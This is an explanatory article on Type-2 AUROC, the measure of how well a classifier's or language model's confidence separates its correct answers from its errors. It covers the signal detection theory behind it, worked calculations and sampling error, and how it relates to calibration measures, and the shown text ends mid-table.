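# Type-2 AUROC: measuring whether a classifier's confidence tracks its own errors

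## Deciding and judging one's own decisions

Type-2 AUROC measures how well a classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve from signal detection theory. The measure equals the probability that the classifier gave more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help find the errors, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer received more confidence than every wrong one. Psychologists developed the measure to study metacognition, which is what people know about their own mental performance. Machine learning researchers use the same measure, often calling it failure-detection AUROC.

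### What a classifier outputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "fox". A neural network trained for this job computes one number per class, the logit, and a larger logit favours its class. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1 to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

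T is a setting called the temperature, usually 1. Logits of 3, 2 and 0.5 for cat, dog and fox give softmax values of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, so the classifier predicts cat, the class with the highest value. A language model also computes softmax values each time it produces a piece of text. Its classes are the tens of thousands of words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and it often draws one at random, using the softmax values as probabilities, instead of taking the highest.

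The 0.69 looks like a 69% chance of being right, but nothing in the formula makes it one. Raise T to 2 and the value for cat drops to 0.53. The predicted class is still cat, and the prediction is exactly as likely to be right as it was before. (Whether such numbers match real frequencies is the question of calibration.)

Accuracy describes a classifier's answers as a group, but someone who has to act on a single answer wants to know whether that one is likely to be wrong. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that used a model's uncertainty to decide which mammograms radiologists should read. The researchers took 41,469 past breast screening exams and had an AI model estimate the probability of malignancy for each, along with how uncertain that probability was. They set thresholds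 on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In the 38% of exams where the model was certain, they used its classification alone. Two radiologists read the rest as usual. This scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled about as many women. It missed one cancer that the radiologists had caught, in an exam that the model had classed as normal with certainty. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, warned that the probability of malignancy is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

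The same problem occurs when language models state their confidence in words. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68.4% of its answers. It got 79% of those right, barely higher than its 78% accuracy on all the questions.

*K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) defines metacognition in a neural network as the network's ability to estimate its own likelihood of being correct. This is more modest than the self-knowledge the term suggests in a person. Psychologists had most of the methods needed to measure this ability by 1960.

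### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is an account of decisions under noisy evidence. According to *Statistical Decision Theory*, it took shape at MIT and the University of Michigan in the early 1950s and is named after the standard experiment, in which an observer has to say on each trial whether a signal is present. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the central idea to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who proposed that a sensation, such as how heavy a weight feels, varies from one occasion to the next because of random noise in the nervous system. On this view, a person who picks the lighter of two weights as the heavier may do so because it felt heavier that time, rather than because they were guessing.

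Wixted's main example is a memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees them mixed with 25 new ones and calls each face "old" or "new". Each face produces a memory signal, and the signal's strength is a position on a single evidence axis. Old faces produce stronger signals on average, but strengths vary within each group, so the groups form overlapping bell curves. The participant picks a point on the axis, called the criterion, and calls every face above it "old". The hit rate is the share of old faces called "old", and the false alarm rate is the share of new faces called "old".

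Now take two participants. A has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, and so gets 84% right. B has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 0.50, and gets 74% right. It seems obvious that A has the better memory, but signal detection theory disagrees. Its measure of sensitivity is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

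Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For A the sum is about 1 − (−1), and for B about 2 − 0, so both have a d′ of 2.0. They differ only in the criterion, which the theory measures as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A sits at 0, midway between the curves. B sits at −1, one standard deviation towards the liberal side, and so says "old" more readily. (The formulas break down at rates of exactly 0 or 1. A common repair is to count half an error, so that 25 hits out of 25 become a rate of 0.98.)

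One observer can produce many pairs of rates by moving the criterion. With d′ fixed at 2.0:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (liberal) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84 |
| 1 (conservative) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 74 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. For an observer with no sensitivity, the curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. As sensitivity increases, the curve bows towards the top left corner and the area grows towards 1.

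The area is the probability that a randomly drawn old face has a stronger signal than a randomly drawn new one. If the signals follow two bell curves of equal width, the difference between the two signals has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 2.0 gives an area of 0.92. The definition of the area does not assume bell curves, and Wixted recommends it for applied work partly because real data often violate the assumption of equal width.

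"Signal" and "noise" can label any two situations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to when a language model should act, so a hit is acting when it should and a false alarm is acting when it should not. In a two-class classifier, the evidence is the difference between the two logits, and the criterion is zero.

The theory assumes that an observer can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. This seems to hold roughly for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 14 comparisons in which a change meant to bias the models' responses had room to shift them. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, but d′ moved reliably in only three.

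### Type 1 and Type 2 tasks

In a Type 1 task, the observer classifies states of the world, for example by deciding whether a face is old. In a Type 2 task, the observer then judges whether that decision was correct.

Galvin and colleagues (2003), who set out the theory of Type 2 tasks in detail, use the example of a caller who reports a flare while doubting that it was one. This makes sense because ignoring a real distress flare could lead to deaths, while a false report sends rescuers on a wasted trip. A sensible caller therefore adopts a liberal criterion. Suppose flares and harmless lights are equally common, and the caller has the same d′ and criterion as participant B. For a light that only just reaches the criterion, the "harmless" curve is e², or about 7.4, times as high as the "flare" curve, so the chance that it was a flare is 1 in 8.4, or 12%. The caller is right to report it,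 and would also be right to add that the report is probably mistaken.

| | Type 1 task | Type 2 task |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was it a flare? | Was my decision correct? |
| Events to tell apart | Flare or other light | Correct or incorrect decision |
| Response | "Flare" or "no flare" | High or low confidence |
| Hit | "Flare" when there was one | High confidence in a correct decision |
| False alarm | "Flare" when there was none | High confidence in an incorrect decision |

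Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, state the difference in terms of probabilities. Type 1 measures such as d′ describe how responses relate to stimuli, while Type 2 measures describe how confidence relates to accuracy. The hits and false alarms in the right-hand column give a separate ROC curve, and the area under it is Type-2 AUROC.

The distinction dates from 1959, when Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner, and separately Pollack, drew it in work on listening. Listening experiments lead naturally to it. In a typical one, a person hears a word through noise, writes down what they think it was and rates how sure they are. With dozens of possible words, there is no single signal to be present or absent, and so no obvious hit rate. But each answer is either right or wrong, so one can still ask whether the ratings distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The same is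 true of a modern classifier with a thousand classes, because the Type 2 task always has two options, however many the Type 1 task has.

### Why a confidence rating is not always Type 2

Type 2 tasks usually involve confidence, but not all confidence ratings are Type 2 data. Whether they are depends on which events the ratings are used to distinguish.

Participants in a face memory test often answer on a six-point scale from "definitely new" to "definitely old". Each step on the scale works as a separate criterion, so a single session yields several points on an ROC curve. Although the answers express confidence, this is a Type 1 curve because it shows how well the person separates old faces from new ones.

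The same ratings can serve both purposes. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), language models judged whether an item had an internal or an external source and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The Type 1 analysis gave each rating a sign based on the choice, so "internal" with a confidence of 5 became +5 and "external" with a confidence of 5 became −5. It then measured how well the signed ratings separated internal items from external ones. The Type 2 analysis dropped the sign, so both answers counted as 5, and measured how well the ratings separated correct judgments from incorrect ones.

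Some papers make the opposite mistake and label a Type 2 task as Type 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three language models answer factual questions. The signal was a correct answer, the noise was an incorrect answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model had assigned to the words of its answer. This is a Type 2 task by the definition of Galvin and colleagues, since the events are the model's own successes and failures. Yet *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes this set-up as the Type 1 framework, and treats how well the same log-probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones as a separate "Type-2 question". Dai and Wang define both their "Type-1" hit rate and their Type 2 hit rate as the share of correct answers with confidence above a threshold, and only the threshold differs. Comparing the two rates therefore compares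 two points on one curve, and doesn't show how a model's confidence relates to its ability to do the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) keeps the two types separate, because its Type 1 rates depend on which of two stimuli was shown and the confidence rating comes afterwards.

Cacioli also gave the models a multiple-choice test with four options, and predicted that sensitivity on this test would agree with sensitivity in the confidence data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, sensitivity was 3.31 on the test and 1.39 in the confidence data. Cacioli attributes the mismatch to near-perfect scores on the multiple-choice test and too few subject areas to compare. Those are real problems, but picking the right answer out of four is a Type 1 task, and there was never much reason to expect it to give the same number as a Type 2 task.

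In a Type 2 task, the decider's own answers create the two groups that confidence is supposed to separate, so changing the answers changes the groups. In the memory test, the experimenter settles which faces are old before the participant sees any of them. Cacioli expected a higher temperature to shift the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged, but had flagged in advance that this might fail because temperature also changes the answers. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the area under the curve in fact rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and the set of questions. Accuracy fell, with the base version of Llama-3-8B dropping from 59.2% to 33.6% on trivia questions. Cacioli attributes the larger area to a wider spread of log-probabilities, since the models had not learned new facts. The area at the higher temperature was also measured on a different set of answers, far more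 of which were wrong.

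## How the Type-2 ROC curve and its area are computed

Computing a Type-2 AUROC requires the classifier's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was correct. Suppose a classifier answers eight questions, five correctly with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and three incorrectly with confidences of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40.

### From one threshold to a curve

Choose a threshold, say 0.75, and count any confidence at or above it as high. The eight answers then fall into a two-by-two table:

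| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 (Type 2 hits) | 2 (Type 2 misses) |
| Wrong | 1 (Type 2 false alarm) | 2 (Type 2 correct rejections) |

The Type 2 hit rate is 3/5, or 0.60, and the Type 2 false alarm rate is 1/3, or 0.33.

Fleming and Lau advise against converting the two rates into a d′, as one would in a Type 1 task. The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, but confidence in correct and incorrect decisions does not follow that shape if the evidence behind the Type 1 decision does. A "Type 2 d′" can therefore change just because a person becomes more willing to report high confidence. The ROC curve avoids this assumption by using every threshold instead of one.

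To draw the curve, start with the threshold above all eight confidences and lower it past them one at a time:

| Threshold | Answer at this confidence | Type 2 false alarm rate | Type 2 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Correct | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | Correct | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | Correct | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | Correct | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.8 |
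| 0.60 | Correct | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

The false alarm rate goes on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. Each correct answer moves the curve up by 1/5, and each wrong answer moves it right by 1/3. The area under the curve consists of three columns, one for each wrong answer, with heights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Each is 1/3 wide, so the area is 2.2/3, or 0.733.

On a four-point rating scale, Fleming and Lau count ratings of 2 to 4 as high, then 3 and 4, then only 4. This gives three points between the corners of the graph. Rahnev and Fleming (2019) used a six-point scale in the same way in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, which gives five points.

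### Why the area is a probability

Each column corresponds to one wrong answer, and its height is the share of correct answers with higher confidence. Two correct answers rank above the wrong answer at 0.85, four rank above the one at 0.65, and all five rank above the one at 0.40. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 11 of the 15 correct-wrong pairs, and 11/15 is 0.733, the same as the area.

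The general proof also has to deal with ties. Let t_1 > t_2 > … > t_m be the distinct confidence values. Let a_k be the share of correct answers with a confidence of exactly t_k, and b_k the share of wrong answers with that confidence. The hit rate at threshold t_k is then H_k = a_1 + … + a_k, with H_0 = 0. When the threshold drops to t_k, the curve moves right by b_k and up by a_k. If both kinds of answer occur at t_k, it does so along a sloping straight line, and the slice underneath is a trapezoid with width b_k and average height H_{k−1} + ½a_k. Adding up the slices gives:

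Area = Σ_k b_k (H_{k−1} + ½ a_k)

Now read the terms as probabilities. A random wrong answer has confidence t_k with probability b_k. A random correct answer has more confidence than that with probability H_{k−1}, and the same confidence with probability a_k. So if C is the confidence of a random correct answer and E that of a random wrong one,

Area = P(C > E) + ½ P(C = E)

The half for ties comes from the sloping line, which cuts its rectangle in two.

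Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this result to radiologists, who wanted to know how well a reader's ratings of scans separated diseased patients from healthy ones. They pointed out that the area also equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. This leads to a quick way of computing it. Rank all the answers from lowest confidence to highest, let tied answers share their average rank, and add up the ranks of the correct answers to get R. With n_C correct answers and n_E errors,

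Area = [R − n_C(n_C + 1)/2] / (n_C n_E)

In the example, the correct answers have ranks 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 26. Subtracting 15 gives 11, the same number of pairs as before. With 1,000 correct answers and 280 errors, the formula requires sorting 1,280 numbers instead of making 280,000 comparisons.

Hanley and McNeil also relate the area to a forced-choice test, in which a reader sees one diseased and one healthy scan and must say which is which. The area equals the expected share of right choices. In the Type 2 version, someone would see only the confidences of one correct and one wrong answer and pick the higher as the correct one. With the eight answers above, they would be right 73% of the time.

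### Values of 1, 0.5 and below

The area is 1 whenever every correct answer has higher confidence than every error, even if the confidences are low and close together. For example, it is 1 if all correct answers have confidence 0.31 and all errors have 0.30.

Confidence can help identify errors even when the area is 0.5. Suppose that half the errors have a confidence of 0.99, the other half have 0.01, and all the correct answers lie in between. Half the pairs are then in the right order, so the area is 0.5, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every error. The area can also hide differences between curves. As Hanley and McNeil note, two curves can cross and still have the same area.

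When the area is below 0.5, errors tend to get more confidence than correct answers. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) labels such values "inverted", and *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* mentions earlier findings that some leading language models produce "anti-informative" confidence. An inverted readout can still be useful, because reversing the order of its scores turns an area of 0.3 into 0.7. But the decision to reverse it should be based on separate data, because a useless readout's area will fall below 0.5 about half the time by chance.

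The area is undefined if a classifier's answers are all correct or all wrong, because there are no pairs of a correct answer and an error to compare. When there are no errors, for example, the false alarm rate is zero divided by zero. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports the area as undefined when all the answers in a condition are correct, and also when all the confidence ratings are the same. The second rule is a convention, since identical ratings make every pair a tie and the definition gives exactly 0.5. Either rule can distort an average over conditions, because the first excludes the conditions in which the model did best at the task and the second excludes some in which confidence was useless.

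### Rescaling and rounding

Applying a strictly increasing function f to the confidence leaves the area unchanged, because f(C) > f(E) exactly when C > E, and f(C) = f(E) exactly when C = E. Converting probabilities to percentages, squaring them or taking their logarithms therefore gives the same area.

The function has to be the same for every answer. Exponentiating the average log-probability used in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities (a token is a word or word fragment), and the same area. Using the total log-probability instead could change the area, because that multiplies each score by the length of its own answer, and long answers sink in the ranking. (Changing the softmax temperature can also reorder answers when there are more than two classes.)

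Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use this invariance to derive a simple formula for the area. Confidence between 0 and 1 can't follow a normal distribution exactly, so they assume that its log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for correct answers and errors. If the mean for correct answers is d standard deviations higher, the area is Φ(d/√2), as in a Type 1 task. The formula also gives the area for confidence itself, because log-odds increase strictly with confidence. A d of 1.4 gives an area of 0.84.

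Rounding, however, can change the area because it gives the same score to answers that had different ones. If the classifier in the example reported only "high" or "low", with the cut at 0.75, 6 of the 15 pairs would be in the right order, 7 would be tied and 2 would be in the wrong order. The area would fall from 0.733 to 9.5/15, or 0.633. But rounding every confidence down to the nearest tenth raises the area to 12/15, or 0.80, because it ties 0.85 with 0.80 and 0.65 with 0.60, two pairs in which the error had the higher confidence.

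In larger samples, a coarse scale usually lowers the area. If the chance of being correct rises consistently with confidence, the full curve bends towards the top left, and straight lines between a few of its points run below it. In Hanley and McNeil's example from a Type 1 task, a reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale. Straight lines between the points gave an area of 0.893, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

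Studies of language models often have to use coarse confidence scales. *Concurrent Criterion Validation* builds a four-level score from two choices, whether the model keeps or withdraws its answer and whether it bets on it. Keeping and betting scores 3, keeping without betting 2, withdrawing but betting 1, and withdrawing without betting 0. Any other four numbers in the same order would give the same area, but swapping the two middle levels might change it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models through yes-or-no judgments, which give only a single threshold, so it also computes the area from a continuous confidence score. For its 3-billion-parameter model, the area was 0.601 before training and about 0.75 after.

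Even a scale with 101 levels can be coarse in practice. The six models that Dai and Wang tested each used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Ties at the top of the scale limit the area. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was about the same on answers rated 100 as overall, and the exact figures imply that about 69% of its correct answers and 65% of its errors had that rating. A correct answer can at best tie with an error rated 100, so even if all the other errors ranked below every correct answer, the area would be at most 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.69/2, or 0.57.

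Dai and Wang report an area of 0.79 for this model. Their figures are averages over three sets of questions, so the calculation is only approximate, but averaging seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. One of the published numbers may be wrong.

### Sampling error

An area computed from a test set is an estimate, and another test set would give a somewhat different one. For an area A, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as:

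SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_C − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n_E − 1)(Q_2 − A²)] / (n_C n_E)

Q_1 is the probability that two random correct answers both outrank a random error. Q_2 is the probability that one random correct answer outranks two random errors. The extra terms are needed because pairs that share an answer are not independent. For example, an error with a confidence of 0.99 ranks above the correct answer in nearly all of its pairs.

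One can estimate Q_1 and Q_2 from the data, but Hanley and McNeil also offer a shortcut that needs only the area:

Q_1 = A / (2 − A)

Q_2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an area of 0.84 from 1,000 correct answers and 280 errors, Q_1 is 0.724 and Q_2 is 0.767. The standard error is 0.011, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.86.

The shortcut assumes that the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions, with more spread in the higher-scoring group, which here is the correct answers. If each answer were scored by doubt instead of confidence, the errors would score higher. The area would be the same, but the shortcut would give a standard error of 0.015. Assuming bell curves of equal width instead gives 0.013. When correct answers bunch near full confidence and errors are more spread out, as often happens with softmax values, 0.015 is the better estimate.

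The manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, recommends a 1988 method by DeLong and colleagues over Hanley and McNeil's. DeLong's method makes no assumption about the distributions. In the example of eight answers above, the five correct answers outrank 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of the errors, and the three errors rank below 2/5, 4/5 and 1 of the correct answers. The variance of the area is the variance of each list divided by its length, added together, which gives 0.078/5 + 0.093/3 = 0.047. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.22, so the estimated area of 0.733 is too imprecise to be of much use. The three errors contribute twice as much to the variance as the five correct answers.

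Accurate classifiers make few errors, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the area. If the area is again 0.84, but with 10 errors and 1,000 correct answers, the first version of the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.044. With 100,000 correct answers and the same 10 errors, the standard error is still 0.043. The distribution of confidence on correct answers is then known very precisely, but the distribution on errors is still estimated from only 10 examples.

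This problem arises in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), in which OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano had to decide from invented case descriptions whether a patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer's disease or depression. The model was right in all but seven of the 108 trials that had a correct answer (93.5%), and its area was 0.876. The standard error is 0.05 or 0.09, depending on the version of the shortcut. With the larger one, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 1.04, above the maximum possible area of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that such symmetric intervals fail when the area is close to 1, because the estimates are then skewed towards 0.5.

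Nazzal's trials were also not independent, since each case appeared with three wordings of the prompt. Five of the seven errors came from three cases. Nazzal accounted for this in the regression analyses by treating the three trials of each case as a cluster, and it makes sense to do the same for the area.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula and can handle clusters. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, and recomputes the area. After several thousand repetitions (Dai and Wang used 10,000), the middle 95% of the results serve as the interval. When prompts are repeated, one draws whole cases instead of single trials. The bootstrap doesn't make up for having few errors, though. If one drew single trials from Nazzal's data, about 7 in every 10,000 samples would contain no errors and so have no area, and the rest would reuse the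 same seven errors.

Psychologists can get more errors by running more trials or making the task harder. In the experiment that Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed, the difficulty kept adjusting so that people were right about 71% of the time, which left about 145 errors in 500 trials. One of their analyses used only about 122 trials per person, and its estimates were visibly more variable. To make sure that the smaller number of trials did not explain their results, they cut the larger sets down to the same size 100 times and averaged the areas.

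Comparing two readouts takes even more data if each has its own test set. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 cases of each kind per readout. A classifier with 95% accuracy has to answer about 3,500 questions to make 176 errors.

Testing both readouts on the same answers gives a much more precise comparison than testing them on separate sets of the same size. An error that is hard to spot tends to lower both areas, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between them. Suppose each area has a standard error of 0.011 and the two have a correlation of 0.9 across repeated samples. Their difference then has a standard error of about 0.005, compared with 0.016 for separate test sets. A difference of 0.015 would be three standard errors with shared answers and less than one with separate sets.

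A paired bootstrap resamples items, keeping both readouts' scores for each item, and recomputes the difference in area each time. A permutation test converts the scores to ranks, randomly swaps the two readouts' ranks within each item, and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Both methods assume that the two readouts' scores come from the same decisions, because otherwise the scores cannot be paired.

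### The measure in machine learning

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write failure-detection AUROC as AUROC_f. They compute it using the same two-by-two table and trapezoid sum that psychologists use for AUROC2, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* calls AUC2.

"AUROC" on its own usually refers to the ordinary classification measure, which shows how well a score separates two classes, such as cats and dogs. Jaeger and colleagues and Li and Steyvers both warn readers not to confuse the Type 2 measure with it. The term "failure prediction" is also ambiguous. Dai and Wang use it for the Type 2 quantity, while *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses it for a comparison within inputs that contain an error, which measures whether a signal is stronger when the error makes the model's final answer wrong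 than when the model recovers. The safest way to tell what an AUROC measures is to check which two groups it compares.

Much of the measure's use in deep learning goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They wanted to know whether one can predict that a trained classifier will get a particular example wrong, a task they called "error and success prediction". Their confidence readout was simply the highest softmax value. They divided each test set into the examples that the classifier got right and those that it got wrong, and computed the area for the two groups. These are some of their results:

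| Test set | Task | Error rate | Area | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures, 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pictures, 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Wall Street Journal | Parts of speech | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |

They used the Wilcoxon test to check that the areas differed from 0.5, and all of them did.

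Hendrycks and Gimpel also pointed out that the Type-2 AUROC is the same whether one sets out to detect successes or errors. If S is the score of a correct answer and E that of a wrong one, then P(S > E) = P(−E > −S). The other measure they reported, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on this choice. When the aim is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that get flagged. On MNIST this area was only 0.48, although the Type-2 AUROC was 0.97. The classifier got about 169 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. A threshold that flags just 5% of the correct answers flags about 490 of them, so false alarms would outnumber errors by almost three to one even if it caught every error. Type-2 AUROC does not reflect this, because each of its two rates is a share of its own group, however small that group is.

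The paper's second task was to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph shown to a classifier of digits. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and five years later the highest softmax value was still a baseline that was hard for new methods to beat. Researchers in that field also report an AUROC, but theirs compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, whether or not the classifier was right. Work on detecting misclassified examples continued to compare correct answers with incorrect ones.

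The last column of the table shows why Hendrycks and Gimpel called softmax values misleading on their own. The MNIST classifier's average confidence was 0.86 on the digits it got wrong, but the area was 0.97 because its confidence was usually higher on the digits it got right.

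## What the measure ignores: calibration and the overall level of confidence

Type-2 AUROC depends only on how a classifier's confidence ranks its answers, so describing how high that confidence is and whether that level is justified requires other measures.

### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, which is what the area measures. Metacognitive bias is the overall tendency to report high or low confidence at a given level of performance. Its simplest measure is the average confidence. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being correct. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

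P(correct | confidence = p) = p

so that, for example, 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

One can measure bias on any confidence scale, but measuring calibration requires ratings that are probabilities. As Fleming and Lau point out, a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment it comes from, whereas one can compare a rating of 0.7 with how often answers with that rating are correct.

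Fleming and Lau also list "calibration" among the other names for metacognitive bias, but a classifier can be badly calibrated without being biased overall. Suppose a classifier gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and gets 70% right in both halves. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so it is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. It is still badly calibrated, because each confidence level differs from the accuracy in its half by 0.2.

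### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes it by dividing the confidence scale into bins of equal width. In each bin m, one takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the n answers:

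ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|

Take the eight answers from the previous section, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 when correct and 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40 when wrong. If there are five bins, and a value on a boundary goes into the higher one, three of the bins contain answers:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
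| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The ECE is 0.12, and with ten bins the same answers give 0.22. Using only eight answers exaggerates the effect of the number of bins, but *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the need to choose bins among ECE's general weaknesses. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids the choice by using a smoothed version, SmoothECE.

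The ECE can also be low when a classifier makes a few confident mistakes. In a test of 1,000 answers, turning one confident correct answer into a confident error changes the ECE by at most 0.001. *Beyond ECE* (2026) concludes that a low ECE gives no guarantee about risk. A single error affects Type-2 AUROC more, because Type-2 AUROC averages over the errors alone. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, each error accounts for a fiftieth of the area. For high-risk applications, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example, that gap is 0.40 and comes from a single answer.

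### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (f_i − c_i)²

Here f_i is the confidence in answer i, and c_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and the eight answers score 0.20.

The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, reporting f leads to an expected score of

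q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when f equals q.

The same algebra splits the score into parts. Group the answers by confidence, so that group j has n_j answers with confidence f_j, and a share acc_j of them are correct. The average score within the group is (f_j − acc_j)² + acc_j(1 − acc_j). The second term is the variance of correctness within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the total variance, acc(1 − acc), minus the variance between groups. Therefore:

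Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ_j (n_j / n)(f_j − acc_j)²
- Resolution = Σ_j (n_j / n)(acc_j − acc)²
- Uncertainty = acc(1 − acc)

Reliability is similar to the ECE but uses squared differences, so a lower value is better despite the name. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is greatest when half the answers are right. Resolution is the term that Type-2 AUROC resembles. It is high when accuracy is much better at some confidence levels than at others, regardless of the numbers the classifier assigns to those levels.

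The resemblance is inexact because resolution ignores the order of the confidence levels. Reversing a confidence readout turns an area of 0.7 into 0.3 but leaves resolution unchanged. Resolution also can't exceed uncertainty. A classifier whose confidence separates its errors perfectly has an area of 1 at any accuracy, but its resolution is 0.24 if it gets 60% right and 0.09 if it gets 90% right.

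Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who answers 60% of general knowledge questions correctly, and rates every correct answer 90% and every error 80%. By their own formula, this person's resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24, because all the answers rated 90% are correct and none of those rated 80% are. They are therefore wrong to say that the resolution is good but would be even higher with more diverse ratings. Moving the ratings further apart could improve only reliability.

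### Calibrated but useless, useful but miscalibrated

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* describes two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Model B reports 95% when it is correct and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% right. Every pair of one correct and one wrong answer from A is tied, so A's Type-2 AUROC is 0.5, while its ECE is 0. B's Type-2 AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.16. The paper concludes that B's confidence is far more useful because it shows which answers to trust, and that choosing by ECE gives the wrong model.

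It is just as easy to ruin calibration without changing the area. Suppose Model C assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half its answers and gets 90% of those right, and assigns 0.6 to the other half and gets 60% right. Halving every confidence would change these values to 0.45 and 0.30.

| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
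| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
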